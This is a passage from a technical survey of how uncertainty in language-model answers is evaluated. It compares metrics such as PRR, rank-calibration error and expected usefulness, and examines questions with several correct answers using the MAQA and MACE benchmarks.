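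Xinmeng Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, found similar reversals in real data. They had GPT-3.5-turbo answer TriviaQA questions and counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score passed a threshold. Sequence probability looked worse than the other uncertainty methods at thresholds below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8. The choice of threshold matters more when few responses are clearly right or wrong. On Meadow, where the model writes a title for a COVID-19 paper from its abstract, ROUGE-L scores cluster less around 0 and 1 than on TriviaQA, so moving the threshold relabels more responses.

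A threshold is reasonable when the decision is binary. If an archive can publish only summaries with a quality of at least 0.7, then X is the better method for that archive, and the order of the unusable summaries doesn't matter. But the threshold should then come from the archive's needs. A threshold of 0.5 on ROUGE-L is rarely justified this way.

### Counting pairs in the right order

Replacing "right" and "wrong" in the definition of AUROC with "better" and "worse" gives pairwise concordance, the C-index from the grading benchmark in the previous section:

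C = P(uᵢ < uⱼ | qᵢ > qⱼ)

Here *u* is uncertainty and *q* is quality. Only pairs that differ in quality count, and a tie in uncertainty usually counts as half. If quality takes only the values 0 and 1, C equals AUROC.

The six answers form 15 pairs. X gets three of them wrong (D and E, D and F, E and F), and Y also gets three wrong (A and B, A and C, B and C). Both therefore have a concordance of 12/15, or 0.80.

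Rank correlation uses much the same information. Without ties, Kendall's coefficient is 2C − 1, which is 0.60 for both methods. Spearman's coefficient uses the distance *d* between each answer's position by certainty and its position by quality:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

X moves D and F two places each, and Y does the same to A and C, so Σd² is 8 and the coefficient is 0.77 in both cases. (Between raw uncertainty and quality the sign would be negative, since a good method gives better answers lower uncertainty.)

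These measures use only the order of the grades, so they suit rubric scores with uneven steps. However, they don't account for the size of a mistake in quality. Concordance counts a reversal of A and B, which differ by 0.2, as much as a reversal of A and F, which differ by 1. Spearman's coefficient gives extra weight to answers ranked far from their correct position, but it measures that distance in ranks rather than in quality.

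Concordance also assumes that grades for different questions are comparable, because most pairs compare answers to different questions. A biography graded 0.6 has to be better than a recipe graded 0.5, which is doubtful when a benchmark pools tasks with different quality functions. Ties in quality cause a smaller problem. If a judge gives 90 of 100 answers a 4 out of 5, most pairs have equal quality and drop out of the calculation, so the result depends mainly on the other ten answers.

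### PRR with graded quality

Vashurin and colleagues object that rank correlation says little about how much a system gains from using an uncertainty score. They prefer PRR, whose calculation is the same as with right-or-wrong labels, except that it averages grades. If q₁ is the quality of the most certain response, q₂ that of the next and so on, the average quality of the *k* most certain responses is

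Q(k) = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ) / k

The area under the curve is the mean of Q(k) over all values of *k*, and PRR compares three such areas:

PRR = (area for the method − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

For the six answers, random order gives an expected quality of 0.50 however many of them remain. The other curves are:

| Answers kept | Method X | Method Y | Perfect order |
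|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

PRR is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.88 for X and (0.65 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.60 for Y. X scores much higher even though both methods make the same number of pairwise mistakes, of the same size.

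The difference arises because PRR gives more weight to mistakes among the most certain answers. The most certain answer contributes to all six averages and is the only answer in the last one. The least certain answer contributes to one average, where it is one of six. In the sum of the six averages, the weights by position are 2.45, 1.45, 0.95, 0.62, 0.37 and 0.17. Y swaps two answers that differ by 0.4 in positions 1 and 3, which lowers the area by 0.4 × (2.45 − 0.95) / 6 = 0.10. X swaps two answers with the same difference in positions 4 and 6, which lowers it by only 0.4 × (0.62 − 0.17) / 6 = 0.03.

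This weighting makes sense for a system that answers only when it is very sure. A system that rejects only the worst one or two of the six answers would do better with Y (see the rows for five and four answers). The result therefore depends heavily on the range of rejection rates. If the curve stops at 75% rejected, as it does in the experiments of Goloburda and colleagues, the row with a single answer drops out. PRR is then 0.82 for X and 0.80 for Y, so nearly all of the gap came from that row. With thousands of answers, no single row has this much effect, but the most certain answers still get extra weight.

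PRR takes averages, so it assumes that equal differences in grade are equally important. Suppose a new judge gives B 0.95 instead of 0.8 and C 0.90 instead of 0.6, with the other grades unchanged. The order of the six answers and the concordance of both methods stay the same. But Y's mistakes now involve three answers of almost equal quality, and its PRR rises from 0.60 to 0.90, while X's stays at 0.88. On a rubric with uneven steps, the choice of numbers for the grades can decide which method has the higher PRR.

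PRR does not depend on the overall level or spread of quality. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues point out that if every response scores between 0.9 and 1.0, the area under the rejection curve is high for any uncertainty method, even a useless one. Subtracting the random area and dividing by the largest possible gain corrects for this, but the result no longer shows how large the gain is. If the six grades ran from 0.95 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, X would still have a PRR of 0.88, although rejecting answers would hardly improve quality. Vashurin and colleagues' complaint about rank correlation applies to PRR here too, and only the unscaled curve shows whether rejection is worthwhile. If all responses have the same quality, the denominator is zero and PRR is undefined.

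A negative PRR means that a method does worse than random rejection. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, with AlignScore as the quality score, P(True) had a PRR of −0.51 on answers of 7 to 24 characters from two language models. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that these models may have been too small to detect gaps in their knowledge.

### Rank-calibration

Xinmeng Huang and colleagues start from the requirement that higher uncertainty should mean lower quality on average. Their measure uses the regression of quality on uncertainty,

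reg(u) = E[q | U = u]

which is the expected quality of responses whose uncertainty is *u*. If a method meets the requirement, this function always falls as *u* rises, and the 10% of responses with the lowest uncertainty are also the 10% with the highest expected quality. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between the two rankings:

RCE = E_U[ |P(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U)| ]

U is the uncertainty of a randomly chosen response, and U′ is that of a second, independently chosen response. For each response, the first probability is the share of responses whose expected quality is at least as high, and the second is the share whose uncertainty is no higher. The formula uses only ranks, so it works equally well for entropies, which have no upper limit, and for scores between 0 and 1.

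Suppose each of the six answers is its own group, so that its expected quality is its grade. Under X, answer F has the fourth-lowest uncertainty and the sixth-highest quality, so its gap is |6/6 − 4/6| = 2/6. Answer D has the sixth-lowest uncertainty and the fourth-highest quality, which also gives 2/6. The other four answers have no gap, so the error is (2/6 + 2/6) / 6 = 1/9. Under Y, A and C have gaps of 2/6, and the error is again 1/9 because gaps count equally at the top and bottom of the ranking.

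Real uncertainty scores rarely repeat exactly, so a researcher can't average the quality of all responses with one particular score. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues instead sort the responses by uncertainty, divide them into 20 bins of equal size, and average the quality and the uncertainty in each bin. For each bin, they then take the difference between the share of the other 19 bins with equal or higher quality and the share with equal or lower uncertainty. Because this estimate leaves each bin out of its own comparison, it gives 2/15 instead of 1/9 for both X and Y.

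Mistakes inside a bin don't affect the error. If the six answers go into two bins of three, X and Y both have an average quality of 0.8 in the more certain bin and 0.2 in the other, so both have an error of 0. Wide bins hide mistakes, but narrow bins contain few responses, so their averages are noisy.

The error also doesn't measure how strongly quality depends on uncertainty. It is 0 for a method whose average quality falls steadily from 0.51 in the most certain bin to 0.49 in the least certain, and also for one whose average quality falls steadily from 1 to 0. The first method would be almost no help in deciding which answers to reject, and its PRR would probably be close to 0.

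High values are also hard to interpret, because the formula gives an error of 1/2 both for a continuous score that carries no information and for one that ranks every response backwards. In practice, chance differences between bins put an uninformative score's bins in random order. With 20 bins, random order gives an error of 0.35 on average, which is a more realistic value for a useless method.

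#### Experiments with rank-calibration error

Xinmeng Huang and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, on Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google) and on SQuAD (questions about a given passage). GPT-3.5-turbo also wrote titles for Meadow. With ROUGE-L as the quality score, GPT-3.5-turbo had these errors:

| Uncertainty method | TriviaQA | Meadow |
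|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.113 |
| Average dissimilarity of sampled answers | 0.126 | 0.130 |
| Eccentricity, a measure of how widely the sampled answers spread | 0.151 | 0.278 |
| Stated confidence | 0.181 | 0.289 |

On Meadow, eccentricity and stated confidence performed closer to random order than to sequence probability. But sequence probability wasn't always best. For the chat version of Llama-2 on Natural Questions, at the higher of two sampling temperatures, its error was 0.211, compared with 0.035 for average dissimilarity.

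Stated confidence had its worst result on Natural Questions, with an error of 0.487. Ties could produce an error this high even if GPT-3.5-turbo was not more confident in its worse answers. If a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence, most bins have equal average confidence, and these ties bring the estimate close to 0.5.

A plot of quality rank against uncertainty rank shows where a method fails, which a single number doesn't. On TriviaQA, such a plot showed that eccentricity assigned high uncertainty to many good answers.

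The estimates depend on the amount of data. When only a fifth of TriviaQA was used, the error for sequence probability rose from 0.038 to 0.061, because noisier averages put more bins out of order. That is higher than its error on Meadow, which has only 1,000 responses, or 50 per bin. The gap between the two datasets in the table may therefore reflect their size more than the method. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues describe the estimates as fairly stable for moderately large datasets, but acknowledge that they haven't analysed the statistics thoroughly.

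Even without a threshold, the error still depends on the quality function. In the paper's full results for TriviaQA, the error for sequence probability is 0.038 with ROUGE-L and 0.146 with METEOR, another word-overlap score. Average dissimilarity has a lower error with METEOR, at 0.131. The paper's text describes the errors for sequence probability on TriviaQA as close across four quality functions, but the values it quotes match its results for SQuAD.

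#### What ranks leave out

Rank-calibration error and ordinary calibration error are related only when they are zero. For right-or-wrong labels, Xinmeng Huang and colleagues prove that an order-reversing rescaling can turn a score with zero rank-calibration error into a perfectly calibrated confidence. The rescaling is the regression function, which replaces each uncertainty value with the accuracy at that value. Conversely, any order-reversing transformation of a perfectly calibrated confidence gives an uncertainty score with zero rank-calibration error. Huang and colleagues also show that for any two values above 0 and up to 1/2, some confidence score has the first as its rank-calibration error and the second as its calibration error.

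Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, make the practical objection that a model can be arbitrarily overconfident or underconfident and still be rank-calibrated. If a model reports confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for three groups of answers whose average quality is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the order is perfect and the rank-calibration error is 0. But a user who took those confidences literally would trust nearly every answer. Concordance, rank correlation and PRR have the same limitation.

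### Confidence as a forecast of the grade

Calibration to expected quality requires that responses with a confidence of 0.7 have an average quality of 0.7. The confidence is then a forecast of the grade, as in the nosebleed example, rather than the probability of being right.

Vashurin and colleagues test such forecasts with the mean squared error between confidence and quality, after scaling quality to run from 0 to 1. Suppose X gives its six answers, from most to least certain, confidences of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Confidence differs from quality by 0.4 for F and D and matches it for the rest, so the error is (0.16 + 0.16) / 6 = 0.053. If X halves all its confidences, every ranking measure stays the same, but the squared error rises to 0.118.

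A method that gives all six answers a confidence of 0.5 has an error of 0.117, slightly lower than that of X with halved confidences, although it doesn't rank the answers at all. Squared error combines two quantities:

E[(q − c)²] = E[(q − E[q | c])²] + E[(E[q | c] − c)²]

The first term measures how much quality varies among responses with the same confidence *c*. The second measures miscalibration, or how far *c* is from the average quality of those responses. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated because the average quality is 0.5, so all of its error comes from the first term. Vashurin and colleagues use squared error to measure calibration, but squared error can also be lower because the confidence score is better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Reporting both terms would separate this effect from calibration.

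Vashurin and colleagues also propose two ways to turn a raw uncertainty score into a prediction of quality, both of which need a held-out set of graded responses. One divides these responses into bins by uncertainty and uses the average quality in each bin as the confidence. The other uses isotonic regression to fit a curve in which predicted quality never rises as uncertainty increases. They introduced the second because binning can reorder the responses and so unpredictably change how well the method ranks them.

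Xinmeng Huang and colleagues recommend binning because it can move a group of responses in the ranking when their uncertainty is misleading. A correction that preserves the order can't improve a bad ranking. When they applied binning to semantic entropy for GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, with METEOR as the quality score, the rank-calibration error fell from 0.209 to 0.047 on held-out data. However, the correction applies to one benchmark, and they leave methods that work across benchmarks to future work.

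A calibrated confidence is only as meaningful as the grade it predicts. If good summaries typically get a ROUGE-L score of 0.3, a well-calibrated method reports a confidence of about 0.3 for a good summary, which a reader who didn't know this would take for a warning. Scores such as COMET first need rescaling to run from 0 to 1, and the choice of end points changes every confidence value. Squared error also treats equal steps in the grade as equal differences in quality, so, like PRR, it has difficulty with rubrics whose steps are uneven.

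### Expected usefulness

Wang and Holmes derive a calibration test from decision theory. A similarity function measures how useful a response would be if some other response were the true answer. They treat the model's probability distribution as its beliefs about the true answer, so the expected usefulness of a response is its average similarity to answers sampled from the model.

Suppose a model answers "Where was Marie Curie born?" ten times, with "Warsaw" six times and "Poland" four times. Suppose also that identical answers have a similarity of 1, and "Warsaw" and "Poland" have a similarity of 0.5. The expected usefulness of "Warsaw" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and that of "Poland" is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A model that picks the response with the highest expected usefulness answers "Warsaw" with a confidence of 0.8. If it gives a randomly sampled response instead, the expected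 usefulness is close to the consistency score, which is the average similarity between sampled answers.

The test compares this expectation with the usefulness of the response when judged against the reference answer. If *c* is the expected usefulness and *S* is the usefulness actually obtained,

error = E[ |E[S | c] − c| ]

Wang and Holmes write this in terms of risk, the negative of usefulness. In practice, they group responses with similar values of *c* into bins. Suppose three bins of equal size have expected usefulness of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and obtained usefulness of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The gaps are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the error, their average, is 0.1. A plot of obtained against expected usefulness also shows the direction of the gaps, here overconfidence in the first bin and underconfidence in the last. The method needs no threshold. If usefulness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong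 one, the formula reduces to the ordinary expected calibration error.

This approach can also ignore variation that doesn't matter to the user. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is confident in its answer but supports it with different facts each time. Few of its responses entail one another, so semantic entropy is high, as it would be if the model were uncertain of the answer. Expected usefulness would also be high with a similarity function that compares only the answers, correctly indicating confidence.

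They tried the test on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, with ten samples per question and GPT-4o mini rating the similarity between answers. Expected usefulness generally had a lower calibration error than P(True) or stated confidence, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common human misconceptions. They acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours their method, because only expected usefulness used the similarity function that also graded the answers.

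Their results also suggest that how much instruction training appears to harm calibration depends on what is being calibrated. An earlier study had found that training models to follow instructions raised the calibration error of token probabilities by 0.1 to 0.2. Wang and Holmes compared Llama-3.1-70B before and after such training and found a much smaller increase for expected usefulness, again except on TruthfulQA. Some of the increase in the earlier study may therefore reflect the wording of answers more than their content.

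A graded target is more clearly useful for translation, since few translations are simply right or wrong. For translations from English into Kurdish and Tamil, Wang and Holmes measured usefulness with chrF, which compares short sequences of letters with those in a reference translation. The average calibration error was 0.083 for GPT-4o, 0.104 for GPT-4o mini and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Wang and Holmes then used graded quality to test whether uncertainty can show where more examples would help. Each model translated 500 sentences per language with four example translations in its prompt, and some sentences could be passed to the same model with 128 examples, which takes more compute. The best sentences to pass on are those that the extra examples would improve, which aren't necessarily those with the worst translations. Wang and Holmes estimated how much uncertainty more examples would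 remove, an epistemic measure, and compared it with total uncertainty. For the two GPT models, the epistemic measure consistently beat random selection, while total uncertainty didn't always. PRR would not reveal this difference, because it tests whether a score identifies low-quality outputs, not whether it identifies outputs that the system can improve.

A model can have a low calibration error while predicting the wrong distribution of grades. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a response being perfect (1) or worthless (0), so its expected usefulness is 0.5. If all such responses score exactly 0.5, the calibration error is 0, even though the model gave that score no probability. Wang and Holmes define a stricter form of calibration that compares whole distributions of usefulness, but the error they compute compares only the averages.

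### A probability for every grade

Yukun Huang and colleagues compare the distributions directly. As the previous section described, their methods give a probability for each grade from 0 to 5. For a grade *s*, let h(s) be the probability that the model gives to its answer receiving that grade. The calibration error for that grade is

ECE(s) = E[ |P(grade = s | h(s)) − h(s)| ]

and the total, which they call ECE-M, weights each grade by how often it occurs:

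ECE-M = Σ P(grade = s) × ECE(s)

In the example of mediocre responses, the model put half of its probability on the top grade and half on the bottom one. It gave no probability to the grade that occurred, so ECE-M has its maximum value of 1.

ECE-M treats the grades as unordered categories. If every answer gets a 4, a model that is certain of a 3 and a model that is certain of a 0 both have an error of 1. Yukun Huang and colleagues therefore also calculate the correlation between the average of the predicted grades and the average of the judge's grades. The correlation takes the distance between grades into account, but it doesn't change if the model overestimates every answer by the same amount.

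Their results include a case in which ECE-M alone is badly misleading. On ASQA, a baseline that put nearly all of its probability on the lowest grade for every answer had an error of 28.2%, slightly better than the 29.0% for self-grading, but its correlation with the judge's grades was 0.7%, so it was practically useless. An error this low can occur when the six grades are equally common. A model that always predicts a 0 with certainty then has an error of 5/6 for grade 0 and 1/6 for each of the others, and weighting each by 1/6 gives a total of 10/36, or 27.8%. On news summaries the same baseline had an error of 77.2%, probably because most summaries got the same high grade.

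Wang and Holmes criticise these metrics as hard to interpret, because Yukun Huang and colleagues leave open both the similarity measure and the way of combining errors. But Wang and Holmes's own framework also requires the user to supply a similarity function. Their second criticism is only partly fair, because ECE-M has a definite formula, though weighting by frequency is one choice among several. The clearer advantage of expected usefulness is that its error is in the same units as the grade. An error of 0.1 means that forecasts miss the average quality by 0.1, while an ECE-M of 10% has no such simple interpretation.

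The third metric of Yukun Huang and colleagues, selective F1, measures how well a model picks out its good answers. The model keeps an answer if it assigns a high enough probability to the answer's grade being at or above a quality threshold. Precision is the share of kept answers that reach the quality threshold, recall is the share of good answers that the model keeps, and F1 combines them. The metric again depends on a quality threshold, which in their experiments is the first grade above the best model's average score. Adding a stronger model to the comparison could therefore change the threshold for all the others.

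Selective F1 also depends heavily on how good the answers are. If 83% of a model's summaries reach the threshold and it keeps every summary, precision is 83%, recall is 100% and F1 is about 91%, even if the model can't tell good summaries from bad ones. In the experiments, a baseline that asked the model whether its summary was right or wrong had an F1 of 90.6%, but its correlation with the judge's grades was only 11.2%. On ASQA, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the best answers of five models and had the best selective F1, at 76.7%, but it also had the highest ECE-M and the lowest correlation.

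## Questions with several correct answers

A multi-answer question is clearly worded and has more than one correct answer. An example is "Can you name an animal that lives in the desert?" Grades help when an answer is partly right, but they don't help here because "camel" and "scorpion" both deserve full marks. Researchers have to decide what a correct response must contain and how to interpret uncertainty scores that rise even when every answer is right. The next section covers questions whose wording allows more than one reading.

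### How probability splits

Suppose a question has *N* equally good answers, and a model knows all of them and has no reason to prefer one. It gives each a probability of 1/*N*. The surprisal of an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, so here it is

−log(1/*N*) = log *N*

If a model gives each of *N* different correct answers with equal probability, the surprisal of each answer is log *N*, which is 0 for one answer, 0.69 for two and 1.79 for six. Semantic entropy averages this surprisal over the answers, so it also equals log *N*. Two sampled answers agree with probability 1/*N*, so consistency falls from 1 with one answer to 0.17 with six. All three measures indicate more uncertainty as *N* grows, even though the model is never wrong and isn't missing any facts.

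Real models seldom split their probability so evenly. If a model gives "camel" 0.9 and "scorpion" 0.1, its semantic entropy is 0.33. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, however many others it has learned. Log *N* is therefore the upper limit on entropy for a model that gives only correct answers.

*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2025) illustrates the problem with two questions. For "Which country has the longest coastline?", an unsure model gives the USA 0.30, Canada 0.27 and Russia 0.26, and only Canada is right. For "Which are renewable energy sources?", a model gives solar 0.48, wind 0.45 and fossil fuel 0.02. A system that requires a probability of at least 0.5 would reject the top answer to each question, although the second model has put at least 93% of its probability on correct answers.

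Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, show the same effect on consistency. They compare "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol for headaches?" with "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" For each question, 18 of 20 sampled answers are correct. All 18 correct answers to the Tylenol question are acetaminophen, so the confidence is 18/20, or 0.9. For the other question, 6 correct answers are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen, and Wang and colleagues give the confidence as 0.3.

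That figure is the share of samples that answered "acetaminophen". If the model had answered "ibuprofen", the more common answer, its confidence would have been 0.6. Comparing all pairs of samples doesn't require picking an answer, and gives about 0.81 for the Tylenol question and 0.43 for the other. The gap is smaller than in the published example but still large, and the score doesn't show that the disagreement is between two correct answers.

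Some methods have this problem less than others. With P(True), the model can check whether ibuprofen is correct without having to choose between ibuprofen and acetaminophen. Researchers can also avoid the split by giving the model a fixed set of options. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to separate gaps in factual knowledge from the variety of valid continuations. But the problem remains in ordinary use, where people rarely supply the options.

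### Naming one answer and listing them all

A question can ask for any one correct answer or for all of them, and the two tasks are scored differently. If the question asks for one, a response is correct if it matches any entry in the reference list. If it asks for all, the researcher compares the response's list with the full reference list. As with the claims in a biography, wrong entries lower precision, missing entries lower recall, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

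One MAQA question asks who judged the first season of the television show *Britain's Got Talent*. The reference answers are Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden. David Walliams and Alesha Dixon joined in later seasons, so they are wrong answers.

| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 | Label if the lists must match | Label if precision must exceed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowell, Morgan, Holden | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Right | Right |
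| Cowell | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Wrong | Right |
| Cowell, Morgan, Holden, Walliams | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | Wrong | Right |
| Cowell, Walliams | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Walliams, Dixon | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Wrong | Wrong |

Neither binary label handles the incomplete list well. If the lists must match, "Cowell" gets the same label as a response in which every name is wrong. If precision must exceed 0.5, "Cowell" gets the same label as the complete list. When a model answers "Cowell" with low confidence because it can't name the other two judges, its low confidence is reasonable, but the precision rule penalizes it because the answer is labeled "right".

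### Lists in MAQA

The benchmark that Yang and colleagues built has 2,042 questions, and each asks for every correct answer.

| Part | Questions | Origin | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 592 | Natural Questions, which GPT-4-turbo rewrote to ask for several answers | 4.5 |
| World knowledge, long lists | 50 | Wikipedia lists with more than ten items | 32.7 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 200 new questions and 200 adaptations of existing ones | 6.9 |
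| Common sense | 1,000 | Groups of 5 to 15 yes/no questions, from which the model lists those with the answer "yes" | 4.0 |

GPT-4-turbo also rated the rewritten questions for clarity and completeness, and three of the researchers then had to agree on each answer list. The common-sense part, almost half the benchmark, is a less natural case of several correct answers. It combines separate yes/no questions, and the model answers with the letters of those it judges true. If the model works through them in alphabetical order, it has no choice about which letter to write first, so there is little reason for its probability to be split among the correct letters.

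Yang and colleagues tested five uncertainty methods. Three use the probabilities for the first token of each answer in the list: the highest probability, the entropy, and the gap between the two highest probabilities. The other two use only the model's text output. In one, the model rates its confidence in the whole list from 0 to 100. The other measures consistency across five sampled lists.

Tests of the token methods use a separate correctness label for each answer in a list, while tests of the text methods use one label for the whole list, which counts as correct if its precision exceeds 0.5. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) explain in an appendix to the preprint that requiring perfect precision would have left too few correct lists for a useful test. Neither kind of label penalises a list for leaving out correct answers.

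These are the average AUROC values, multiplied by 100 so that 50 is chance:

| Method | Single-answer questions | MAQA | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 61.9 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| Token entropy | 66.4 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| Stated confidence | 62.4 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Consistency | 78.7 | 78.1 | 76.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that consistency works extremely well whether a question has one answer or several. Its average AUROC hardly changes between the two kinds of question, but it falls from 79.0 to 71.5 for Qwen1.5-7B and rises from 76.9 to 82.6 for Mistral-7B. The table doesn't reliably show how much better consistency is than entropy on MAQA, because consistency is scored on detecting bad lists, while entropy is scored on detecting bad answers within and across lists. The averages for the token methods and the text methods also come from different sets of models.

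When the world-knowledge questions have more correct answers, the model still concentrates its probability on a few tokens but divides it more evenly among them. In a linear fit by Yang and colleagues, the highest token probability of correct answers falls by 0.01 for each additional answer, or by 0.12 between questions with 4 answers and questions with 16. The sum of the five highest probabilities falls by only 0.001 per answer.

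Part of this split comes from the freedom to list answers in any order. When Yang and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to start with the most probable and common answers, the AUROC of entropy on the long lists rose from 60.1 to 78.6. On the other world-knowledge questions it rose only from 73.0 to 74.9. They take this as a sign that the model has an internal order of priority among answers. The instruction may also help because it makes some continuations better than others, so a spread of probability is less often harmless. The size of the gain on the long lists is uncertain because there were only 50 such questions.

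The token methods have a different problem on the reasoning tasks, where the model explains its steps before giving its list. The highest token probability is often above 0.9 and increases after the first answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Another possible reason is that the model has already worked out the list in its explanation and only has to copy it.

They also used recall and F1 as targets for Llama-3-8B. On the shorter world-knowledge lists, the AUROC of consistency was 88.5 for precision, 84.5 for recall and 88.9 for F1. On the long lists, it was 80.8, 90.1 and 91.2. So, at least for this model, consistency also predicts whether a list is reasonably complete, which the main experiments don't measure.

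### Single answers in MACE

Wang and colleagues tested the other task with MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions that each ask for one answer. It covers awards, political offices, administrative regions, numbers, rivers and languages. Each of these six domains has 500 questions with one correct answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six.

The questions follow templates such as "Name one person who received {award} between {lower_year} and {upper_year}". Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the rest of the wording. Questions about rivers and languages instead join up to three subjects with "or", for example by asking for a country that any of three rivers flows through.

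Wang and colleagues tested 15 confidence methods on nine models. Each model gave one answer at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks the most probable token, and GPT-4o checked this answer against the reference list. The methods that need several samples used 20 more answers at temperature 1. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-70B, with confidence and accuracy in per cent:

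| | 1 answer | 2 answers | 4 answers | 6 answers | AUROC, 1 answer | AUROC, full mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 | | |
| Consistency | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| Semantic entropy, as a confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 78.9 | 72.5 |
| Average token probability | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 80.9 | 73.8 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 58.4 | 55.8 |
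| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 66.7 |
| P(True), with other candidate answers in the prompt | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 76.0 | 71.1 |

As the number of correct answers rises from one to six, accuracy rises by 13.7 points while consistency falls by 15.4. Methods based on samples or token probabilities still do best on the full mix of questions, but they lose more of their AUROC than most methods that ask the model a second question. P(True) behaves differently in other models. For Qwen2.5-32B, its average confidence moves in the same direction as accuracy, rising from 69.5 to 78.5 over the same range.

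The entropy over the 20 most probable first tokens also rises, from 1.22 with one answer to 1.68 with six. This is direct evidence that the probability splits before the model has written anything. But the rise of 0.46 is well below the 1.79 that an even split over six answers would add if each began with a different token. Consistency falls by less than a third, while an even split would divide it by six. The model has probably learned only some of the answers, or puts most of its probability on a few.

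Widening a range also makes guessing easier. Someone who knows roughly when a person won an award is more likely to be right if the question allows ten years than if it allows one. Some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses with low confidence. These would lower AUROC even if the model's probability weren't split among several answers, but the low confidence would reflect real uncertainty. Shared templates can't remove this effect, although Wang and colleagues say they keep difficulty comparable.

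Consistency falls by 17.5 points for GPT-4o when questions have six correct answers instead of one, compared with 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the correct answers and so alternate among more of them. To test this, they count the groups of same-meaning answers whose total probability exceeds 0.1, and call this count knowledge coverage.

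This count includes wrong answers as well as right ones, so it measures how widely the samples spread. For GPT-4o, its rank correlation with consistency is −0.82 on single-answer questions and −0.68 on six-answer questions. Knowing several correct answers can't explain the correlation on single-answer questions, because each has only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation on six-answer questions is only −0.06, although the explanation is about these questions. The explanation is plausible, but counting the different *correct* answers among the samples would test it more directly.

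### What happens when the questions are mixed

The fall in AUROC on the full mix doesn't have to mean that a method gets worse at recognising errors on multi-answer questions. Suppose a method gives these confidence scores, and half of the answers in each group are right:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer questions | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Six-answer questions | 0.35 | 0.15 |

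Within each group, every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. If the researcher pools two groups of equal size, pairs of right and wrong answers fall into four equally common kinds. In three of them, the right answer scores higher. In the fourth, a right answer to a six-answer question scores 0.35 and a wrong answer to a single-answer question scores 0.40, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

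This problem gets worse as accuracy rises. If 48.0% of the single-answer responses and 61.7% of the six-answer responses are right, as for Llama-3.1-70B, the problematic pairs become more common and the pooled AUROC drops to 0.68, even though the method still separates right from wrong perfectly within each group.

Whether to use the pooled AUROC or the AUROC within groups depends on the application. A system that applies one confidence cut-off to all questions will reject good answers to questions with several correct answers, and the pooled AUROC reflects that. If the system can estimate how many correct answers a question has, it could use a different cut-off for each group, and the AUROC within groups would be more informative. A researcher who wants to know whether the method detects when the model doesn't know the answer also needs the results within groups.

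Wang and colleagues report AUROC for single-answer questions and for three mixtures that add the two-, four- and six-answer questions in turn. They don't report it for any of the multi-answer groups alone. With four groups of equal size, about three quarters of the pairs in the full mix contain questions with different numbers of answers. The drop in AUROC from 80.2 to 75.3 could therefore come from pooling the groups, from worse separation within the multi-answer groups, or from both.

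A flat average confidence doesn't rule out a pooling effect. P(True) with candidate answers has almost the same average confidence with one answer and with six, but its AUROC is 4.9 points lower with six. Accuracy is higher with six, so if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, the average should rise too. A flat average then means that confidence has fallen for the right answers, the wrong answers or both. Average scores for right and wrong answers at each answer count, as in the example above, would show how much of the drop in AUROC comes from pooling.

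### Do the two tasks explain the different results?

MAQA suggests that consistency works well when a question has several correct answers, while MACE suggests that it doesn't. The most obvious difference between them is that MAQA asks for a list of answers and MACE asks for only one.

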